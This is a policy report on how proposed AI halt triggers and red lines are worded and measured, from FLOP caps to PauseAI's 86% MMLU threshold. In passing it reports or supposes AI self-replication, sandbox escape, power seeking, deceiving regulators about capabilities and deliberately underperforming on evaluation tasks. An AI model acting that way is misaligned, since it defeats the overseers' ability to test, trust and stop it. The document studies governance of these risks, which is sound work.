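# Words or Numbers: How Proposed AI Halt Triggers Define the Point at Which Development Must Stop

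## What is a halt trigger, and what makes one measurable?

A halt trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges someone to stop developing or training AI systems. Most proposals aim at frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies build at great expense. The fear is that a later model could help people make biological weapons or attack critical computer networks, or could escape its makers' control. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). In autumn 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, called for limits on the pace of frontier work. The difficulty is wording the stopping point so that two readers would agree on whether a system has reached it.

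People in the field more often speak of red lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and defined the term for them as a limit that should set off a big response from developers or governments if crossed. The researchers disagreed over whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean a capability, behaviour or use that a proposal says must never occur, whether or not there is any way to detect it. A red line therefore need not be a halt trigger. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where these jurisdictions have prohibitions on general-purpose AI, they mostly cover what people do with it rather than what it can do. A developer can comply with a ban of that kind without limiting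 what it trains.

### The five parts of a trigger

A complete halt trigger has five parts: the property feared, the measure, the cut-off, the body that decides, and the action that follows. For example, a council that wants to Protect swimmers from illness must count the bacteria in the water, set a limit per 100 millilitres, name an officer to read the result, and close the beach when the count passes the limit. Texts on AI tend to have two or three of these parts, and a text can be very exact about one part while another is missing.

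In March 2023, an open letter with more than 1,000 signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* quotes the letter as covering systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model at the time. The action and its minimum length are clear, but power has no measure, so a reader cannot tell whether the pause would cover a small model that beats GPT-4 at chemistry and loses to it at everything else.

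A similar example is Anthropic's offer of November 2026. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. This restricts one use of a finished model and does not halt training. The number of days is exact, but the quoted phrase contains no test for deciding which models count. An exact number also does not make the action adequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes six more model generations once self-improvement takes off, which would mean 84 days of waiting in total, and he finds the offer hopelessly small.

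OpenAI has specified different parts of a trigger. In a statement of the same month, it proposed limiting how smart AI becomes relative to people, because it fears that people could not control something far beyond their understanding. It favours perplexity as the main measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and lower values mean better prediction. The statement includes no cut-off or deciding body, and OpenAI concedes that interpreting such standards will take "some degree of judgment". In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. On another occasion, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow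 frontier development if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. That proposal includes a decider and an action, but no condition more specific than "if needed".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a fuller example, the policy of Magic, a company that builds AI for writing software. If Magic's models exceed set scores on listed benchmarks, the engineers must tell the leadership and the board. If the company has not developed adequate tests for dangerous capabilities by then, it halts further development until the tests are ready. The policy more or less contains all five parts. But the company judges whether its own tests are adequate, so it can lift the halt by finishing them.

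When a text names no deciding body, the developer usually decides. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. The safety testers later told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

### Computation, capability, risk and harm

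The measure can sit close to the danger or a long way from it. Furthest off is the quantity of computation that goes into training a model, which engineers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. For scale, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, according to a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). (FLOP per second is the speed of the hardware, a different quantity, and some proposals cap that too.)

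That treaty's drafters would have preferred to limit capability. They chose computation because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use, while nobody can confidently predict what the resulting model will be able to do. A limit on computation can therefore stop a dangerous run before it starts. But computation is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and model designs raise capability without extra computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models as methods improve. There is also no obvious number to choose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which four leave the figure open and four would forbid training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The best-known figure in force, the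 EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP, triggers extra duties such as model evaluations and incident reports, but not a halt.

Tested capability is more closely related to the danger. Testers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Cybench, for example, is a common benchmark for hacking skill. Testers often compare a model's score with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. A score of 60%, for example, is more impressive if trained virologists scored 40%. A time horizon expresses results as the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled person needs. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

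All of these numbers depend on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompting or further training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the example of GPT-4, which could already reason usefully in written steps before deliberate work on that ability produced the later "reasoning" models. The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and rules during a test. If the harness lets a model run its own code and read the error messages, the model will fix mistakes it would otherwise leave in.

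Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 20 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model, the model has doubled the success rate.

Perplexity, OpenAI's favoured measure, is a test score, but it corresponds to no task that anyone cares about, as Pachocki grants in the same post. On OpenAI's data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the logarithmic version of the scale and GPT-4 about 0.91, while models below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also notes that step-by-step reasoning adds a great deal of capability without improving the score, which is a serious gap if the score is to mark a stopping point. Mowshowitz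 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one metric among several, which seems about right.

Even a perfect capability test would measure only part of the danger, because the harm also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. The third option is therefore a limit on estimated risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Other industries already set such limits. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal but do not yet trust the estimates. They would have companies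 first decide how much risk is too much, then identify the capabilities that would produce it, and act mainly on tests of those capabilities. They would keep computation as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

The scheme is sensible in theory, but it depends heavily on the middle step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no agreement even on what kind of mathematical model should link a capability to a harm.

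The last possibility is to halt only after harm has occurred. This kind of trigger is easy to state in numbers. California's law SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, although it uses the definition to make developers assess risks beforehand. A halt that began only after such an event would have strong evidence behind it but would come too late to prevent the harm. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, objects to waiting for "another warning shot" at all. The evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is hard to attribute an incident to an AI system rather than to the people using it, and that common registers of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution.

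### Four levels of concreteness

Triggers based on the same thing can still differ in how precisely they define it. This report uses its own four levels of precision, which nobody in the debate has agreed to. The first level is a general phrase. The second adds the actor, the comparison and the harm, the third adds a named test, and the fourth adds a cut-off and a procedure. The invented examples below express a worry about AI help with biological weapons at each level.

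*Level one: development must stop if AI could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.* Almost anyone could sign this, which is a real advantage in a petition or at the start of a negotiation. It also covers routes to a weapon that nobody has thought of yet. But it gives no way of telling whether today's models already qualify, since a chemistry textbook helps too. Jackson and colleagues make this complaint about the phrase "meaningful uplift", which in their view picks out the right area of concern and is too loose for consistent enforcement. (What companies have actually written about such weapons is a subject of its own.)

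*Level two: development must stop if a person with basic training in biology becomes substantially more likely to produce an agent that could kill 1,000 people when using the system than when using textbooks and a search engine.* This version is specific enough to debate. The textbook objection no longer applies, because the comparison includes textbooks. The wording is also narrower, and it leaves out help to expert teams and state laboratories, where AI might matter more. "Substantially" is still undefined. Nobody can test the condition directly, because no one may ask volunteers to make a weapon.

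*Level three: development must stop if a controlled trial, in which such people attempt harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a weapon, shows that the system substantially raises their success rate.* This wording lets two laboratories run the same trial and compare results, and lets an outsider criticise the design. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), company frameworks generally lack the evaluations needed to detect when a system crosses their own thresholds. But this wording is less directly tied to the danger, because the trial measures only how people do on the stand-ins, and someone has to argue that those resemble the real steps. The comparison also becomes less reliable over time. As AI is built into search engines and laboratory software, it becomes hard to assemble a control group that has no AI help, and a new model may show little uplift merely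 because the control group already has help from an older one.

*Level four: development must stop if, in a trial with 100 people in each group, run by an independent laboratory with the model's refusals switched off, the aided group succeeds at least twice as often. The developer then stops all training within 48 hours and restarts only with the regulator's consent.* This is the first version that a developer could clearly breach. It also sets the threshold before anyone knows the result. Koessler and colleagues value limits set in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

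However, a numerical cut-off still leaves someone a choice if it has no statistical rule. Suppose that 10 of the 100 unaided people succeed and 20 of the 100 aided ones. The ratio is exactly two, so training stops. But the usual 95% confidence interval around that ratio runs from just under one to about four, so the same data are compatible with no effect at all. If the procedure requires the whole interval to lie above one, training continues. A cut-off also leaves a choice if it doesn't specify how much elicitation the laboratory must attempt. Choosing two rather than 1.5 is a judgement about how much danger people should put up with. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a summit discussion in which participants warned that numbers can conceal such value judgements.

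### Two risks, and two directions of error

Moving up the levels trades one risk for another, a version of the choice lawyers describe as rules versus standards. A developer can meet or avoid a numerical trigger without any change in the danger. A company facing the trial above might train its model to do badly only on the stand-in tasks, and one facing a limit on computation might reach the same capability with less of it. This can also happen without bad faith, as when a model crosses a benchmark score because the test questions leaked into its training data. If the trigger is a phrase instead, readers can interpret it however suits them, and the interpretation that counts is often that of the company that would have to stop.

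Both kinds of wording can halt development too early or too late. A halt comes too early if a model passes a capability threshold but the people who would misuse it have no access to it, or if defences have improved. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds which ignore likelihood will be too strict for this reason. A halt comes too late if the dangerous ability appears before the model reaches the score chosen to signal it. OpenAI admits that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so a cut-off on that scale could err either way. Errors are harder to foresee when the trigger is a phrase, because a cautious official may read "substantially" as covering a model that merely summarises textbooks, while a hurried one may require a finished weapon before applying it.

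## How do scientists' statements and open letters word their red lines?

Scientists have written the best-known lists of AI red lines, and nearly every item on them is at level one, the general phrase. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which later campaigners borrowed from, came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of gatherings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. It covers self-replication, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Its wording would leave a lot open for an inspector who had to decide whether a company's newest model had crossed any of these five lines.

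### The five Beijing lines

An inspector could begin to test the Beijing statement's red line on self-replication. It says no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes building a new system "of similar or greater abilities". To test copying, the inspector can put the model on an isolated machine with its own files, tell it to start a second copy, and see whether it does. But people already disagree about what success in such a test means. A December 2024 paper was titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, replied that the paper showed copying was possible in principle, but that current systems still could not do it at full scale on the internet. The Beijing wording doesn't mention scale, so if the experiments hold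 up, the title is correct and at least one model had crossed the line by December 2024.

Self-improvement is harder to judge because it depends on what the staff do. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie notes in *Charbel Raphael's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, that Anthropic's Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of 2026. If a researcher skims a summary of the model's week and clicks "approve", it is unclear whether a human has assisted. The inspector would have to know how closely people read what they approve, which no test of the model can reveal.

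Under the line on power seeking, no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence", so whether a system has crossed it depends on the meaning of "unduly". Suppose an agent running a web shop asks for a bigger cloud-computing budget because traffic is up, and the owner agrees. An inspector needs an agreed idea of how much power the agent ought to have, and probably some knowledge of why it asked, to decide whether this increase is undue. The power-seeking line is also the only one of the five that concerns what a system does rather than what it can do, so a test before release cannot show whether a system will stay within it, and the inspector has to keep watching after release.

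The red line on weapons is that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". To apply it, the inspector would need to know which actors the signatories meant and what those actors could do without the model. A level-two wording would specify both. The signatories add that no system should violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind states, so the signatories presumably meant that no model should help anyone do what the treaties forbid. If so, this half of the red line at least uses definitions that states have already negotiated.

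The red line on cyberattacks comes closest to a measurable threshold. It rules out systems that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories could have named a sum, as California's legislators did in SB 53. Without one, the inspector has to decide whether "serious" means serious for the victim or for the economy, since a $1 million loss would ruin a dental practice but hardly affect a large bank. The inspector also has to decide what financial loss is "equivalent" to, say, a hospital losing its patient records for a week.

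"Autonomously" is also hard to apply, and an inspector could argue either way about two of the incidents that Segerie lists from 2026. In one, a man using AI agents likely hacked at least nine South Korean banks in about two weeks. The losses could be large, but a person was in charge. In the other, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. Nobody had told them to, but the harm is hard to measure in money.

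Deception is the oddest of the five red lines. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how able or likely it is to cross the other four. "Consistently" has to be defined as a rate, such as nine audits out of ten. More seriously, an inspector fooled by the model will report that the model is safe. To apply the line, the inspector has to learn what the model can do by a method the model can't influence and compare that with the ordinary test results, but an inspector who had such a method wouldn't need the ordinary tests. It's also hard to say that designers have misunderstood whether a model would "unduly" increase its power when nobody has settled what "unduly" means.

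The signatories knew that the list was unfinished. They called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there is a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also wanted governments to register models above certain thresholds of computation or capability, but gave no figures. They were more definite about the burden of proof, which they placed on developers, who should demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Countries whose rules fall short, they said, should lose access to global markets. The burden of proof matters more than any of the adjectives, because vagueness in a word like "substantially" helps the developer if a regulator has to prove that a model substantially helps weapon designers, but hurts the developer if it has to prove that the model does not.

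### What the later Dialogues added

The Dialogues later became more exact about procedure, but not about the red lines themselves. The next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, concentrated on how to enforce the Beijing list, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

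IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training.

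That is a halt trigger in outline, with an action (no more training), someone to decide (the independent experts) and a place for a cut-off. But the signatories did not name a capability to measure or set a warning level, and they wrote that red lines still needed "further scientific consensus". The requirement to "convince the scientific community" also calls for a new judgement, which is hard to make because that community disagrees about most things in this area. Still, a warning level has a practical advantage over a red line, because testers can set it at an ability they can safely test, some way short of the one they fear.

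In 2025, Chinese and international scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" at a dialogue on the sidelines of the World AI Conference. *Special Edition*, a newsletter's recap of the conference, reports that they called again for red lines and also called for research on systems that are safe by design.

### A call for lines without lines

Two months later the demand reached a much wider public. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which Segerie directs, and The Future Society, a civil-society organisation, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, among them 15 winners of Nobel prizes or the Turing Award. Another is Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whose company went on to propose a measure of its own in November 2026. The signatories urge governments to agree on "clear and verifiable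 red lines", operational and with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The text of the call contains no red line. (PauseAI, a campaign group that signed it, does name a benchmark score in its own proposal.)

The organisers put examples in a list of frequently asked questions instead. Six would prohibit certain uses of AI: handing it nuclear launch decisions; using weapons that kill without meaningful human control; social scoring and mass surveillance; using systems that pass themselves off as human; generating child abuse material and making manipulative contact with minors; and using superhuman persuasion on whole populations. Four more concern systems' ability to mount cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate or improve themselves, and resist being switched off.

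Most of these examples would not stop development. The weapons example prohibits deployment, and the cyber example prohibits "uncontrolled release", so a company could train such a model, keep it in-house and comply. Only the examples on self-replication and on switching off mention development. The second prohibits developing a system that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of it. A company can test this fairly well for a model that runs only on its own servers by holding a shutdown drill. A model that anyone can download arguably fails on release, because nobody can recall the copies.

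The Global Call's organisers credit its self-replication example to a consensus of Chinese and US scientists, but its wording is weaker than that of the Beijing statement. It covers systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The Beijing statement omits "significantly" and requires human assistance as well as approval. On a natural reading, a model that redesigns itself with human approval but no human help would breach the Beijing line but not the Global Call's.

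The cyber example has moved in the other direction. In 2025 it covered only agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". By mid-2026 the organisers had added three minimum cases: mass password-phishing attacks that novices could run, an attack on well-defended infrastructure that an AI carries out alone from beginning to end, and finding and exploiting unknown software flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". The last phrase is an improvement because an inspector could compare the number of days between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation with the number defenders need to repair it. This brings the example to level two, although it is still unclear how often attackers must outpace defenders before the pattern counts as systematic.

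The call does not specify the lines because, according to its organisers, the definitions have to come out of talks between scientists and diplomats. Segerie was more candid on LessWrong, where he wrote that including a specific line would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure about the wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good. The team also left out the word "extinction", because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text that included it. This is a good way to run a petition, but it leaves nobody able to tell what the signatories would accept.

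### Are the lines red?

Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs LessWrong, raised this drawback with Segerie soon after the launch. He was glad of the project overall, but none of the lines seemed "very red" to him, meaning bright and clear. He cited a demand that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had just made in the Security Council, that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka thought that current systems already lowered them a little, and asked whether Guterres therefore wanted to ban all AI development immediately. Segerie replied that this was Guterres's line and not the campaign's, and agreed that some proposed lines were useless.

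Habryka then considered the campaign's own examples. He wrote that the one on weapons of mass destruction was arguably already met, that governments already used AI for mass surveillance, and that many systems already impersonated people. On self-replication, he saw models steadily improving on the relevant benchmarks, with no natural place to draw a line. To show the problem, he made up three red lines of his own: no AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, none that communicates inaccurate things, and none that takes water from communities short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies, but he could find nothing in the form of the campaign's examples that distinguished them from his. He feared conflict later, once people discovered they had signed up to drastically different things.

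Segerie conceded that lines about AI behaviour have a grey area, but he did not think this made them unworkable. He argued that where there is no natural threshold, people should agree on one, as regulators in aviation and nuclear power did when they settled on a figure such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He didn't much care if the figure was ten times higher or lower, so long as there was a threshold. The number need not be in the treaty, since a technical body could set it and update it as the science improves.

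He suggested starting by harmonising the thresholds that companies have already written for themselves. One of his examples came from OpenAI's framework, under which the company halts development if a model speeds up AI research so much that, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

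Habryka is right about the form of the examples. The made-up lines show that an inspector could not act on most of them. These lines are weaker evidence about the campaign's substance, because help with a pandemic weapon is far worse than a factual error, and a campaign can reasonably tell governments which dangers to address first. His other point, about signatories who agree only on the phrase, has not yet had a real test because governments have not started negotiating the wording.

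Segerie's defence of arbitrary thresholds also holds up to a point. A speed limit of 50 works well enough even though it is no more natural than 48, but drivers can measure their speed. Nuclear regulators can argue over a factor of ten because engineers have methods for estimating how often a reactor will fail, whereas Koessler and colleagues do not yet trust such estimates for AI. The other half of Segerie's reply, harmonising company thresholds, is weaker because, as he complained when announcing the Global Call, nothing prevented a company from setting its threshold too high or having none. Negotiators who start from the companies' texts will have to correct for that, so they will still be writing new lines.

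### The attempt to measure them

The Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, held a closed session in London on 4 December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries began trying to turn red lines into measurable thresholds. They came from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) collects the ideas from the session that won notable support, a lower bar than full consensus.

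The participants were most concrete when they proposed rules about what a model may access or change instead of relying on judgements about the model. To limit power seeking, they discussed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud-computing services. An inspector can check this against a list of permissions without deciding what counts as undue influence. They also discussed an outright ban on models that update their own internal parameters while in use, which an engineer could check for.

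Both rules, however, miss some dangerous cases. A model that writes the training code for its successor does not change itself, so it would pass. Some participants pointed out that a capable model could get around access restrictions by persuading people to fetch things for it.

The participants had more difficulty with capability thresholds. For loss of control, they proposed triggers tied to particular increases in capability, which would bring automatic restrictions and could justify slowing development or stopping it entirely. This is as close as the session came to a halt trigger, but the report describes the thresholds as "yet to be defined". The participants explained that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, and that because this process is continuous, any limit will look arbitrary and somebody will contest it. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed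 disagreed about whether to have regulatory red lines at all.

Participants suggested a method only for manipulation. They proposed uplift studies, which would also measure what the AI achieves by itself, to test whether a system raises the ability to manipulate "beyond an acceptable threshold". This wording is level three because the threshold has no numerical value. Participants doubted that anyone could define "material" manipulation or prove that a system had caused a particular psychological harm, since effects vary between people and often appear late.

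Several of them concluded that governments may never act on harms of this kind if they wait for the "quantifiable evidence" that the industry asks for, which is an argument against requiring precision at all. This objection is stronger for slow, diffuse harms than for a model that can attack a power grid, because that ability can be tested before anyone suffers.

The session also produced a sensible division of labour. Governments would set the safety outcomes and acceptable levels of risk, and licensed private certifiers would work out the technical criteria and check models against them. Participants compared this to the certification of electrical goods and other products. A law could then stay in general words while someone else maintained the numbers, much as Segerie had suggested for a treaty. But "acceptable" is hard to define, and the scheme leaves that task to governments, which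 had not yet done it.

### The deadline

December 2026 has arrived without the agreement that the signatories wanted. The organisers had proposed that governments endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February and that a UN dialogue in Geneva define clear ones in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would welcome them or a group of willing states would open treaty negotiations. As of mid-2026, the campaign's own record lists six workshops, contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and six areas of risk that came up independently at every workshop. People therefore agree on which risks to worry about, as they more or less did in Beijing in 2024.

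UN officials are still asking for international limits on AI. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, pushed for red lines and independent verification in September. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that at an AI safety summit in Barbados he asked for a multilateral framework by next year. That would be after the Global Call's deadline.

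A General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on AI proposed by Russia in November, but it dealt with other matters, such as access for developing countries and the danger of monopolies. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) gives the vote as 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. The two countries that matter most disagree sharply. In the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

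Better wording would not have closed that gap by itself. Of the examples, autonomous weapons have the longest diplomatic history, with UN discussions going back to 2013. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg discusses a recent setback to efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on them. In September 2025 Guterres wanted a legally binding instrument within a year, but in November 2026 he was urging governments to launch the negotiations.

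### A ban with conditions for lifting it

Red lines usually set conditions for stopping development. The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, instead calls for an immediate prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets conditions for governments to lift it. There must first be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition has a measure, so it is unclear whether agreement among 80% of surveyed researchers would count as broad consensus, who would choose those researchers, and whether strong buy-in would require one favourable opinion poll or years of support.

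This wording is as open to dispute as Beijing's, but a dispute has the opposite effect. Under Beijing's wording, the developer can keep training while people argue about whether a model "substantially" helps weapon designers, whereas here the ban stays in place while they argue about whether a consensus is broad. This favors people who fear a late halt more than an early one, but those who expect great benefits from the technology have reason to worry that some scientists will always disagree and the ban will never end.

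The statement's signatories describe superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so somebody must still decide which projects the ban covers. A company can maintain that its next model will fall short of that definition, and it may well be right each time. Segerie, who supports stronger lines, called superintelligence "very blurry" in his exchange with Habryka and thought there was a substantial chance of reaching it gradually. The definition also describes a finished system, but a ban on development has to stop a training run before anyone knows what it will produce.

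The discussion of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, raised a different doubt, about whether exact wording is what is missing. In a thread on Anthropic's refusal to pause, Segerie described the statement as a feat of coordination that nobody had yet backed with more than "OpenAI's very minimal pause". He wrote that he would accept a published safety standard from Anthropic with outside verification, but that a company gives up nothing by publishing a standard and that what is lacking is political will. A company that paused for even a week would give something up, so a pause would be better evidence that it means what it signs.

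He has a point about credibility, but a company that pauses without written conditions can resume whenever it likes. Segerie made this complaint in a post when OpenAI certified its own safeguards as "adequate" on 20 July. He also wrote that it was time to set out the red lines more clearly, along with the specifications for lifting a pause.

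## What happens when a trigger names a benchmark score?

Few proposals for a halt name a test and a score. PauseAI has published one that does, and the companies Magic and xAI have put numbers into their safety policies, although xAI's numbers would not stop anyone from training a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, covers twelve company policies. Magic's and xAI's rely heavily on benchmarks, and most of the others do not. Microsoft explains in its policy that it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible across different models while people are still learning how to assess the risks, which is a fair reason, though the flexibility goes to Microsoft.

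### From GPT-4 to 86%

In October 2024, PauseAI wanted governments to forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone could guarantee their safety. PauseAI (2024) counted a model as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters (adjustable numbers), if its training took over 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its capabilities were "expected to exceed GPT-4". Like the open letter of March 2023, the capability condition was flawed because it didn't specify a measure.

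By February 2025, PauseAI had changed its capability condition to cover models "expected to exceed a score of 86%" on MMLU, while keeping its conditions on parameters and computation (PauseAI, 2025). Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published this benchmark in 2020. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including abstract algebra, virology and professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25%.

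PauseAI does not explain the 86% figure in its proposal. But OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 when it launched the model in March 2023, so the figure is almost certainly GPT-4's score, rounded down. If so, PauseAI kept its threshold at GPT-4's level and expressed it as a number.

Replacing the comparison to GPT-4 with an MMLU score made the trigger much easier to apply. Anyone with access to a model can run MMLU cheaply, without a laboratory or volunteers, and should get roughly the same result as the developer. The score averages over subjects, so there is no longer a dispute about whether a model that beats GPT-4 at chemistry but loses to it at history has crossed the threshold. The threshold is also fixed. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025, so a regulator applying the old wording would first have had to decide which version to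 use, and might eventually have had none to test.

GPT-4 itself exceeds the new threshold by about 56 questions out of 14,000, so a rule that began as "more powerful than GPT-4" now includes GPT-4. (The condition on computation probably included it already, since the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Policy Proposals* (2023) put GPT-4's training at around 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.) A gap of 56 questions is also small enough to be due to chance. If the questions are a random sample of what examiners could have asked, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 86% will usually score between 85.4% and 86.6%.

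A bigger problem is that PauseAI did not specify how testers should run the benchmark. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model with three settings for how long it reasons before answering. OpenAI's model card gives its MMLU score as 85.9% on the lowest setting and 90.0% on the highest, so the setting determines whether the model is over the line. Supporters of a halt would be right to count the score on the highest setting, but the rule has to specify that setting.

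### The trouble with "expected"

In other respects the February 2025 text is one of the more complete triggers proposed, with both a measure and a cut-off. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would approve new training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. The action is also clear, since no training would be allowed unless the developer could guarantee safety. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen, in which case the ban would be permanent.

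The weak point is the word "expected". PauseAI wants to stop dangerous models before they exist, so the agency has to apply the cut-off to a forecast score for a model that nobody has trained yet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what an existing model can do, but cannot set an upper bound or reliably forecast what future models will be able to do. A model that scores 88% is capable of at least 88%, but a model that scores 84% may be capable of a higher score that the testers failed to bring out.

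Suppose a company has a model that scores 84% and wants to train a slightly larger one. It tells the agency it expects 85.5%. The agency's staff expect 87%, but they can't prove it, and the text does not specify whose expectation counts. If the company goes ahead and the model scores 88%, the forbidden model already exists, and the company can say it made an honest mistake.

PauseAI's text offers a partial remedy because it also requires oversight during training. Inspectors could test the unfinished model every week and stop the run when it passes 86%. The lower bound is enough here, because a model that scores 86% has definitely reached that level. Inspectors would still miss abilities that appear only after later work on the finished model, such as training it to reason at length. But they would no longer depend on anyone's forecast, and I expect a serious treaty would use this version.

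### What the line would catch today

An 86% line would now cover almost any ambitious general-purpose model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, scored 87.3% in July 2024, before PauseAI adopted the number. Another such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single data-centre chip. The February 2025 text would require a university to guarantee the safety of a model like these before training it. It would arguably require the same of a hospital that wanted to train a downloaded copy further on its medical notes, because it does not distinguish new models from additions to old ones. Only narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in images, are clearly exempt.

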